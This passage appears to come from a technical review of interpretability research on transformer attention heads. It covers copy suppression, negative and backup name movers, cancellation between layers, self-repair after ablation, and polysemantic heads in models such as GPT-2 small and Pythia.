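*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) provides broader evidence that contributions cancel. Oskin trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and measured how much of a written vector's direction remains at the output. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. Direct logit attribution (DLA) should therefore be least reliable for early heads.

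Oskin also added up the contributions of single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution, as when +8 and −7 leave a net of 1. A prediction seems to rest on 3,000 to 200,000 components if one measures each component's share against the sum of absolute contributions, but on dozens if one measures it against the net. Oskin attributes most of the opposing contributions to the general upkeep of the residual stream. The totals don't show which component canceled which, so they don't measure erasure directly.

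### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Some suppression depends on what the model is about to predict. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which they call L10H7. They describe its main role in three steps, illustrated here with the text "All's fair in love and".

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, in this case "love".
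2. At "and", head 10.7 forms a query from this prediction. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other tokens, such as "war".

The weights support the last two steps. The researchers represented each token by the output of the first MLP, which works better than the raw embedding in GPT-2 small. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of" and "the".

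To test the second step, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, because earlier components write in that direction to predict the token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key came from the same token. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token already in the text, so the head was not just matching identical tokens, even though GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Head 10.7 therefore attends to earlier occurrences of the token the model is about to predict.

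The three steps also occur on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of positions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of the head's reduction in the model's loss. All three steps took place in 80% of the sample.

To estimate how much of the head's behavior this explains, they designed an ablation that removes everything except copy suppression. At each position, it keeps only what the head brings from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point. From each of those tokens, it keeps only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They compared the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

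share explained = 1 − (divergence when only copy suppression remains) / (divergence when the head's direct effect is mean-ablated)

The result was 76.9%. Other measures and a stricter treatment of attention gave different figures.

| What remains of the head | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression, with the head's real attention weights | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| The same | Average change in loss | 82% |
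| The same | Absolute change in loss at each position | 45% |
| Attention recomputed using only the predicted token's direction in the query | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted constants for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

The first three rows take the head's attention weights as given, so they don't show how strongly the head responds to a particular text. The last two rows test this directly, and the account is much less complete there. For comparison, the same kind of ablation preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, though none reached head 10.7's 76.9%.

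McDougall and colleagues believed they had given the most comprehensive account at the time of any component's role in a language model. Yet the first of the three steps they describe happens outside the head. The head's weights specify a general rule, which is to lower the prediction of whichever earlier token the residual stream already predicts, but earlier components determine which token that is. If they predicted "war" instead of "love" after "All's fair in love and", the rule would not lead the head to suppress "love".

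In the IOI task, for example, head 10.7 attends to "Mary" more than to "John", and the largest contributions to this difference come from the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Slightly more than half of each contribution comes from a part of the name mover's output that is perpendicular to the unembedding of "Mary". The researchers don't know what that part represents.

Two heads that look similar can have different functions if one of them cannot read an earlier head's prediction. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which one head copies tokens and another attends to the same tokens and suppresses them. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't respond to what the copying head has written. It seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's effect. A researcher who looked only at attention patterns and value-output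 maps might give this head and head 10.7 the same explanation.

### The negative name movers

Copy suppression explains why the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the right answer on the IOI task. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so the negative heads lower its logit. The correct answer in an IOI sentence always appears earlier, so a head that suppresses copying always looks harmful on this task. On ordinary text, 10.7 lowers the average loss, although it worsens the prediction at almost as many positions as it improves. It also suppresses copying on repeated random tokens, lowering the logit of the token that an induction head would raise.

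Once negative head 10.7 has lowered a token's logit, negative head 11.10 has less to suppress, and up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss passes through 11.10. Because both heads respond to the name movers, DLA overstates how much the name movers add to the final logit of "Mary". Their response also changes when a name mover is ablated, and this change accounts for 39% of the self-repair on this task.

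Copy suppression also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found two heads with the same kind of QK circuit in GPT-2 Medium, both among its three most negative heads on IOI, and weaker cases in Pythia models. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several answers, such as naming cities in a country, in models that include Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In later layers, attention to answers the model has already given lowers their logits. Most heads in these models both promote and suppress tokens, so suppression is not confined to a few specialized negative heads.

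### Hedging or correcting

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model hedge. The training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 reduces the loss by only 0.01, but if the extra confidence is in a wrong token and the correct token's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the loss rises by 0.69. A head that moderates confident predictions can therefore reduce the average loss. McDougall and colleagues found some support for this in head 10.7, whose direct effect spreads probability over more tokens and makes the model less overconfident, while most heads do the opposite.

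These effects could also be a by-product of correcting mistakes. Words that have appeared once in a text are more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy them too often, and later heads may learn to compensate. If so, copying should appear before suppression during training.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, observed that copying developed before suppression in three Pythia models. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia 160M chose the correct name over the repeated one in only 31.7% of IOI sentences, below the 50% expected by chance. Copying heads were raising the repeated name's logit, and the head that suppresses that name in the finished model gave that name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. When the researchers transplanted the fully trained weights of this head, or its counterpart in the larger models, into the early checkpoint, the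 logit difference improved by 35% to 68% of the amount it would by the end of training.

In the transplant, much of the suppression came with the head's own weights, even though the rest of the model was far from fully trained, which suggests that a head's function can be partly local. But this head suppresses the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, whereas GPT-2's negative name movers suppress the correct one. The result supports the idea that suppression can develop in response to copying, but it doesn't establish why heads like 10.7 form.

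### Adjacent layers that write against each other

Cancellation also occurs between whole layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between what different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the additions of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. If both additions have the same length, this means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model.

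Models learn this pattern during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training, had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger. The second layer also responds to the first. When the researchers increased the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input, the second layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed that contribution, the second layer often wrote in the same direction as the first.

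Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a related pattern in Llama 3.1 70B by comparing each layer's output with the whole residual stream. After the first few layers, most of the first half of the model tended to write against the stream. Around the middle, the layers switched to reinforcing it. Csordás and colleagues caution that this measure can miss new features that a layer writes while erasing or strengthening others.

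These results describe whole layers, and a layer's output combines all of its heads with its MLP. An average cosine of −0.2 could mean that the next layer slightly weakens every head's output, or that it erases one head's output and leaves the others alone. Patrawala and colleagues did separate attention from MLPs, and found that the outputs of different attention layers were positively correlated, while each MLP's output opposed both the previous MLP's output and the attention output just before it. So a head's output in these models is more likely to be opposed by an MLP than by another head.

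GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, may be the reason. Much of what researchers know about individual heads, including the IOI circuit and copy suppression, comes from GPT-2, so a head's output may survive less well in many newer models than those studies suggest. Even in a model without the average pattern, one component can still cancel another's output, as head 10.7 shows.

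### Rejected content or general damping

Patrawala and colleagues propose that each layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove those that don't fit. They did not test this, but they found that the second layer reverses some directions almost completely and amplifies others, which would be surprising if it weakened everything equally. Freeing space is a less natural explanation here than in gelu-4l, because when the reversal is immediate, only one layer can use the information.

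Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested the proposal in models with gated MLPs. They measured damping, which is how much less the next layer writes along a vector because that vector is in its input, and then replaced the previous layer's output with other vectors of the same length. In the six models with clear cancellation, the cancellation divided as follows.

| Source of the cancellation | Share |
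|---|---|
| Damping that any random direction receives | 55% to 70% |
| Extra damping for vectors typical of the previous layer | 26% to 41% |
| Damping specific to what the layer wrote at that token | −2% to 12% |

The researchers split one MLP's output into parts that raised the model's loss and parts that lowered it. In seven models, the next MLP damped both at nearly the same rate, though it should damp the parts that raised the loss more if it were rejecting wrong content. The evidence is weaker for models with little cancellation. In three of these, damping at the random rate would account for only 40% to 50% of the cancellation, which met one of the conditions the researchers had set in advance for rejecting their claim.

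Researchers traced the damping to a detail of gated MLPs. Each neuron multiplies what it reads by the value of a gate, and a closed gate is usually slightly negative rather than zero. Suppose a neuron reads and writes along the same direction and its gate is −0.2. If it reads 1, it writes −0.2, which removes a fifth of what was there. Many such neurons together oppose almost anything in the residual stream. When the researchers set the negative gate values to zero in one MLP at a time, the average cosine between adjacent layers in Llama-3.2-1B went from −0.222 to +0.032. Gates don't fully explain which models show the damping, because Phi-3-mini also has them but cancels only weakly.

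Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not measure the damping of individual heads' outputs. If those outputs are also damped, the next MLP will partly cancel a head's output largely regardless of its content. DLA would attribute that reduction to the MLP and still give the head full credit for its original output.

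## Redundant heads and backup heads

Removing a head may barely change a model's predictions for any of three reasons. The head may do nothing on the task. Other heads may do the same work in parallel, and may be sufficient without it. Or other components may change their behavior once the head is gone, which is called self-repair. Ablating one head at a time often can't show which explanation is correct.

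### Two heads that each suffice

Suppose heads A and B can each raise the correct answer's logit by 3, and the only rival answer has a logit of 2. The table gives the correct answer's logit after each ablation.

| Arrangement | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel: both heads always write 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Backup: B writes 3 only when A does not | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
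| Idle: B never writes anything | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Whether two heads work in parallel or one backs up the other, the model still answers correctly after losing either head and fails only after losing both. A researcher who ablated one head at a time and measured accuracy would conclude that neither head matters. Measuring the logit distinguishes the two cases, because ablating one parallel head lowers it from 6 to 3, while it stays at 3 when a backup takes over. A backup must also be in a later layer than the head it replaces, because it has to read that head's output to respond to its absence.

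Removing only B gives a logit of 3 whether B is a backup or idle. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score based on a single head in the intact model can always distinguish the two. They construct a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects, and differ only once another component is removed.

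### Pruning heads

Pruning permanently removes parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. Two studies in 2019 found that models still worked well without many of their heads. In one of them, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig found that they could remove a large percentage of the heads at test time from translation models and from BERT, an early transformer for analyzing text, without much effect on performance.

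Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, added a gate to each head in a translation model's encoder and penalized open gates. On an English-Russian dataset, removing 38 of 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100, by only 0.15 points. Heads with specialized roles, many of them recognizably linguistic, were removed last, so the heads were not interchangeable even though most of them were dispensable.

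Later theoretical work suggests why a model might have both specialized and spare heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyzes a simplified task with one relevant token per sequence and F hidden features to detect. On this task, a model with H heads could lose about H − F of them without much harm. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing a fixed number of key dimensions among several heads reduces interference between the relations they detect, until each head has too few dimensions. It predicts that heads will specialize and that some can be safely pruned.

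Larger models can also often perform a given task without a random selection of their heads, as in Elhelo and Geva's experiment on Pythia 12B. Removing heads chosen by function, or removing related heads together, has a very different effect. In Wang's experiment on GPT-2 small, removing the 25 community members that were not known induction heads destroyed most of the model's copying, although Wang describes them as having almost no effect individually. These heads may not all work in parallel, since some supply input to others and some may respond only when others are gone.

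On some tasks, a model can also perform well without any of the heads in a given layer. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only models on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested whether they could still predict the next number with some of the earlier ones corrupted. Ablating four, six or all eight heads in one layer left accuracy, averaged across layers, close to its usual level. With all eight ablated, no head in that layer could compensate, so the other layers were usually enough. But an average across ten layers can hide one that is essential. If ablating one layer's heads reduced accuracy to zero and ablating those in any of the other nine had no effect, the average would fall by only a tenth.

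### Induction heads that add up

The clearest case of parallel redundancy comes from the two-layer model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, where several second-layer heads became strong induction heads. The researchers tested each one by removing only that head and, separately, by removing all the other heads in the layer.

Accuracy was about 98% when the researchers kept only Head 3 and also when they removed only Head 3, so Head 3 was nearly sufficient by itself, and so were the other heads together. If they had only run the removal test, they might have concluded that Head 3 contributed almost nothing. Keeping one head at a time was more informative, because a head's accuracy on its own closely tracked how strongly it behaved as an induction head.

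These heads are all in the same layer, so self-repair between them is impossible. The researchers conclude that the heads' contributions add up. This doesn't show in accuracy, which can't rise much above 98% however large the correct answer's lead.

### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while looking for parallel heads. Their IOI circuit had several heads of each type, so they mean-ablated all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. They expected this to badly damage the model's performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

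They then repeated the path patching experiment that had first led them to the name movers, this time with the name movers ablated. Several heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues called eight of them backup name mover heads. They admit that the cutoff was arbitrary, since they chose heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%. In the intact model, these eight heads behaved in varied ways:

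| Heads | Behavior on the Mary sentence before the ablation |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Much like a name mover |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John", and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" |

The paper is inconsistent about head 9.7. The main text describes it as copying the subject of a clause, while the appendix describes its output as negative.

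"Backup" is thus a somewhat misleading name, because half of these heads were already performing the name movers' function on a smaller scale. In Gong and colleagues' version of the experiment, the eight heads together contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before the ablation and 1.68 afterward, while the total difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if each group compensates for the loss of the other.

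A larger contribution from the backup heads doesn't prove that they cause the repair. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their normal outputs so they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained, perhaps because other components adjust when the backups can't.

Gong and colleagues also developed a way to find backups without knowing in advance which heads they are. For each candidate head, they compute

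growth = (effect of ablating the head after the name movers are gone) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

A useful head that works independently of the name movers has zero growth, since its effect is the same in both conditions. A backup has large positive growth. The score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone.

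The researchers repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads to check whether the backups were responding to damage in general. Removing these sets did about as much damage as removing the name movers, but the score then did no better than chance at identifying the backups. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

Backup heads' response seems to work through attention. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers copy it, then attend to it more and copy it themselves when the name movers stop writing. When the researchers removed the part of the name movers' output that points along the unembedding of "Mary", most backup heads' contributions barely changed. The backups must therefore be responding mainly to something else in that output, which nobody has identified.

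### The Hydra effect

The IOI results come from a narrow task and a small model, GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that require a known fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they replaced a whole layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured every layer's direct effect on the model's top prediction before and after the replacement.

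McGrath et al. (2023) expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because the removal should also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

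Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, also contributed to the repair by lowering it less when the attention layer promoting that prediction was ablated. Attention accounted for much of the response to ablations in early layers, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from MLPs.

In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer added 2 to the top prediction's logit, removing it would lower that logit by only about 0.6. For layer 23, the layer's original direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensating changes.

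These experiments removed whole attention layers, each containing many heads. When a later layer grows in importance, one head might take over, or several might each do a little more. McGrath and colleagues did not look at individual heads and left open whether the later layer also replaces features that other components would have used.

### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda removed heads one at a time and tested them on the kind of text the model was trained on. They used models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, including one million tokens of training text for Pythia-1B. Let Δlogit be the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation, and ΔDE the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. They define

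self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If no other component changes its output in response, the two changes are equal and self-repair is zero. With resample ablation, the replacement output usually has almost no direct effect on the correct token, so ΔDE is close to the negative of the head's original direct effect.

Many heads in later layers were partly repaired, but the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded a head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, such as head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the result of ablating the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

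The definition covers only contributions to the correct token's logit, so it doesn't show whether later components replace information that a head supplies to other heads. If removing a helpful head makes later components perform worse, the formula gives a negative number, which Rushing and Nanda treat as damage rather than repair.

### Repair by normalization

One of the self-repair mechanisms, the final normalization, requires no response from any head or neuron. Rushing and Nanda noticed partial self-repair even after ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In Pythia models, a layer's heads and MLP read the same input, so the last layer's MLP can't respond to changes in that layer's heads, and only the final normalization comes after them.

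To see how normalization can repair a head, let S be its divisor in the normal run and S′ its divisor after the ablation. The correct token's logit is the dot product of the final stream with the token's unembedding vector, divided by S. If the head affects nothing except the final stream, the logit after the ablation is

new logit = (S / S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

where ΔDE uses the original divisor. Subtracting the original logit gives

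Δlogit = (S / S′ − 1) × logit + (S / S′) × ΔDE

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, the correct token's logit is 15, and S / S′ is 1.02. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

If the divisor stayed the same, the logit would fall by 0.5. It falls by only 0.21, so the change in the divisor offsets 0.29 of the drop even though no other component compensates.

The amount repaired depends on the whole logit, not just on the head's share of it. If the ratio is still 1.02 but the direct effect is only 0.1, the formula gives a change of about +0.2, so removing a helpful head would raise the correct logit. This may explain some cases in which ablation seems to improve a prediction.

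Rescaling changes every token's logit, so its effect on the prediction depends on how much it changes the gaps between logits. If the second-ranked token has a logit of 5, it gains 0.1 while the correct token gains 0.3. The gap grows by 0.2, which is still 40% of a direct effect of 0.5.

The divisor usually shrinks after an ablation because a head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, particularly when many components predict the same token. Removing that output shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore the length. Among the tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M mattered most, S / S′ was above 1 for 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

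Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair, but they caution that this figure is not precise. They calculated it as the average share of the head's direct effect that normalization repaired, on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. They limited each token's share to between 0% and 100% because some raw values were extreme. They point out that the average could also be 30% if normalization more than fully repaired the head on 30% of tokens.

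Normalization matters less for the IOI backups. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors at their normal values, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth. The score also separated them from other heads better, because rescaling had made unrelated heads appear more important.

### Repair by reduced opposition

The previous section described heads and MLPs that partly cancel earlier outputs. When an earlier head is ablated, they no longer have its output to cancel. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 as a result. The head's net contribution is 0.3, so ablating it lowers the logit by 0.3 even though its direct effect was 1. The definition above counts the other 0.7 as repair, although the neuron has only stopped subtracting and has not taken over any of the head's role.

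Rushing and Nanda found neurons of this kind, which they call erasure neurons, in the final MLP layer of several models. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they studied.

Different sets of these neurons respond on different prompts, so they don't form a fixed repair system. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some helping and some hurting, and much of this canceled out. The contributions of the most helpful neurons can therefore add up to more than the total repair.

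On the IOI task, the negative name movers have the same effect, and they account for the 39% of self-repair mentioned earlier. McDougall and colleagues calculated that share by dividing the two heads' change in direct effect by the total change across all later heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, head 10.7 even began to favor the correct name.

### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on when a signal is missing from one that was responding to that signal all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu addressed this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) by changing the signal gradually instead of removing it.

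In one study, researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers set these core neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is their normal value, −1 is their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. At each dose, they measured how much later neurons and directions in attention heads contributed to the correct answer.

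If a later component only switched on when the signal was lost, its contribution should have stayed constant until the dose fell below some level. Instead, for 68 of the 81 components tested, the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

contribution(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose that own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, at λ = 1, the component contributes −2, which works against the correct answer. With the signal removed, at λ = 0, it contributes 1. The component follows the same rule at both values of λ and has less to oppose when the signal is smaller, but a researcher who saw only these two points might say that it had compensated for the missing signal.

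Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative γ, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. The other 16 passed the signal on. The researchers tested the straight lines by fitting them at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicting the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at those two doses, depending on the model. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same kind of rule, and all seven were counterweights.

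Thinking of ablations as doses also shows why different kinds of ablation can disagree. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, so its neutral value is 2. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, a dose of −2, which pushes the model toward "false" harder than the false statement does. Later components respond to this reversed signal, and a researcher might mistake their response for a reaction to missing information.

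Ahmad and colleagues claim that this is the single explanation for self-repair that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Their main experiments cover one task and one answer position, and they selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The lines also describe averages over many statements, while much of the irregularity Rushing and Nanda reported was between individual tokens.

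Normalization is another exception because it can offset the effect of an ablation without any opposing component. It explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, but they mostly replaced one natural value with another, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream as an ablation often does.

### Freezing the other heads' attention

Researchers can block some self-repair by holding fixed where the other heads attend. When Kamath and colleagues did this in their experiment with the sentence about Aunt Sally, they had to change the keys of fewer than half as many heads to stop Claude Haiku 3.5 from repeating "Sally".

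Kamath and colleagues suggest that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head that would not normally attend there starts to. The result supports this, because freezing attention patterns made a difference, which it would not have done if the other heads were only doing parallel work that the intervention left unchanged. But the researchers still had to change several heads after the freeze, so parallel redundancy probably plays a part too. They did not investigate further, and the experiment covers only one kind of prompt.

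Freezing attention patterns doesn't block every kind of repair. A head with a frozen pattern can still copy different content if the residual stream at the attended position has changed. MLPs and normalization can also respond.

### Why self-repair exists

A model's ability to recover from the removal of heads seems like a waste of parameters, because nobody removes heads during normal use. Researchers have proposed several explanations for it.

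Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as an explanation for backup heads, since it trains a network to work without any one part. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but the Chinchilla model in which McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect was not. Neither were the Pythia models in which McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, though it might have increased self-repair in GPT-2. Testing that would require training models that differ only in whether they use dropout.

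McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may involve a "natural dropout", in which it occasionally breaks a component and so favors models that can work without it. They did not test this.

Another explanation, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that each layer revises a draft answer in the residual stream to improve the prediction. On this view, several heads in different layers can do the same job, such as copying a name. Once the earliest active head has done it, the residual stream carries a signal that the job is done, and later heads contribute less. If a researcher removes that early head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead.

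The backup name movers fit this account well. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated. When the researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names on the IOI task too. They also found heads that respond to their own output. When they added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium back into its input, the head's direct effect fell, and adding more reduced it further.

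Other evidence suggests the account doesn't apply to every head. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, and they note that some tasks depend on a sequence of different heads, as with the S-inhibition heads. It is harder for a later head to take over a task that requires several coordinated steps. They also found heads whose direct effect grew, rather than shrank, when they received more of their own output.

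Self-repair may also be a by-product of mechanisms that have other uses. Normalization keeps activations at a manageable scale, and copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text, but both also compensate for missing heads. The results of Ahmad and colleagues extend this idea to other components, since a component that offsets another's output can compensate for its loss without detecting the damage. If self-repair is a by-product, the model is not wasting parameters on backups, at least in the components whose ordinary function is known.

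The by-product explanation accounts better for what happens after an ablation than for the model's structure. It doesn't explain why training produces so many components that oppose one another, or why several heads learn to copy names. Iterative refinement offers an answer to the second question, and the two explanations are compatible. A name mover that makes later heads attend less to "Mary" may be preventing them from repeating its work, and removing it would then produce the backup behavior.

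## Heads with several functions and functions spread over several heads

An attention head can be polysemantic, meaning that it performs several unrelated functions. A label such as "name mover" or "previous-token head" that comes from one task then describes only part of what the head does. Such a label also attributes the function to a single head, but a function can be spread over several heads so that none of them performs it alone. In attention superposition, a model spreads functions over heads in this way and so fits more attention functions into a layer than the layer has heads.

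### A head for line widths, split words and years

Luger and colleagues found a clearly polysemantic head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had identified it as one of the heads that compute the width of a line of text. It attends from a newline to the previous newline, and character-counting heads in the preceding layer help it compute the distance. In ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that the same head also connects pieces that the tokenizer has split apart.

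| Function | Example | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line width | Two line breaks in a row of text | The later newline | The earlier newline |
| Split words | "interpretability" | "ability" | "interpret" |
| Years | "1776" | "776" | "1" |

Three kinds of token pair may reflect fewer than three functions, because tokens that look different to a reader can produce similar vectors inside a head. To check, the researchers took the token pairs for which the head writes the largest vectors, collected its query, key and output for each pair, and ran principal component analysis (PCA) separately on the queries, keys and outputs. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In all three sets, newlines, split words and years formed distinct clusters along the first few directions.

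Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses rather than to test them. A direction with a lot of variation may have no effect on the attention scores, and two functions may differ only along directions not shown in the plot. Here the clusters match the token patterns, and few of the examples they browsed fell outside the three groups, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. A more direct test, which they propose but have not run, would be to find weights for three new heads that each perform one function and together reproduce the original head's output.

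Even in this clear-cut case, the researchers could not fully describe one of the functions. On individual examples, QK attributions paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the three digits after it, which is consistent with the head responding to every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this cutoff, and nobody has explained it.

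### Why a head has room for unrelated functions

Individual MLP neurons are often polysemantic too, but Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron always writes along the same direction and can vary only the amount. A head can use different directions for different functions because it writes into a space of many dimensions, 64 in GPT-2 small.

Suppose r_1 and r_2 are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream, where r_1 represents a newline and r_2 the first part of a split word. The table compares a neuron that responds to both with a head that attends fully to a position containing one of them.

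| Component | Writes when it reads r_1 | Writes when it reads r_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron that reads along r_1 + r_2 and writes along w | w | w |
| Head with W_OV = w_1 r_1ᵀ + w_2 r_2ᵀ | w_1 | w_2 |

The neuron's output alone doesn't distinguish the two inputs, so the model has to represent them by combinations of neurons, which is superposition. By contrast, a later component that reads the head's output along w_1 receives the result of only one function. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition, although superposition may also be present. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether it is present in the line width head.

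A head's functions share one softmax, so if a position's query matched two keys for unrelated reasons, the two functions would compete for its attention. There is little of this competition in the line width head, because its three functions start from different tokens: a newline, the end of a split word, and the last three digits of a year.

A head may also have more features to represent than it has perpendicular directions. In a preliminary study of W_QK, Franco and colleagues tested small heads under this condition, such as a five-dimensional head with 20 features. Most singular vectors still matched a single feature, and the surplus features mainly shared the weakest singular vector. A head can't distinguish features that share a singular vector, so it may match a query with a key from the wrong pair.

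Polysemanticity is a problem when studying a head on one task, but it doesn't rule out studying the head by itself. If each function has its own directions in the head's weights, a researcher can in principle describe the functions one at a time, although earlier components still determine what the head reads.

### How common polysemantic heads are

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), Kissane and colleagues made an early attempt to count polysemantic heads, those with several functions, by inspecting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, they checked whether the ten sparse autoencoder features it contributed to most shared a theme. All ten features shared a theme in only 14 heads, so they estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic. In another eight heads, all but one or two of the features shared a theme.

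The researchers supported this by testing head 10.2, whose features suggested that it both copies numbers and completes web addresses. They zero-ablated each head in layer 10 in turn on artificial texts for both tasks, and removing 10.2 raised the loss far more than removing any other head.

The 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a function. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of a text and raise the logits of related words. Kissane and colleagues counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but acknowledge that one could also call it a general context head with a single function. The answer selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is ambiguous in the same way, because its uses involve separate sets of features but follow one template, and PCA shows no separate clusters. Ten features are also a small sample, so a head that seems to have one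 function may have others further down the list.

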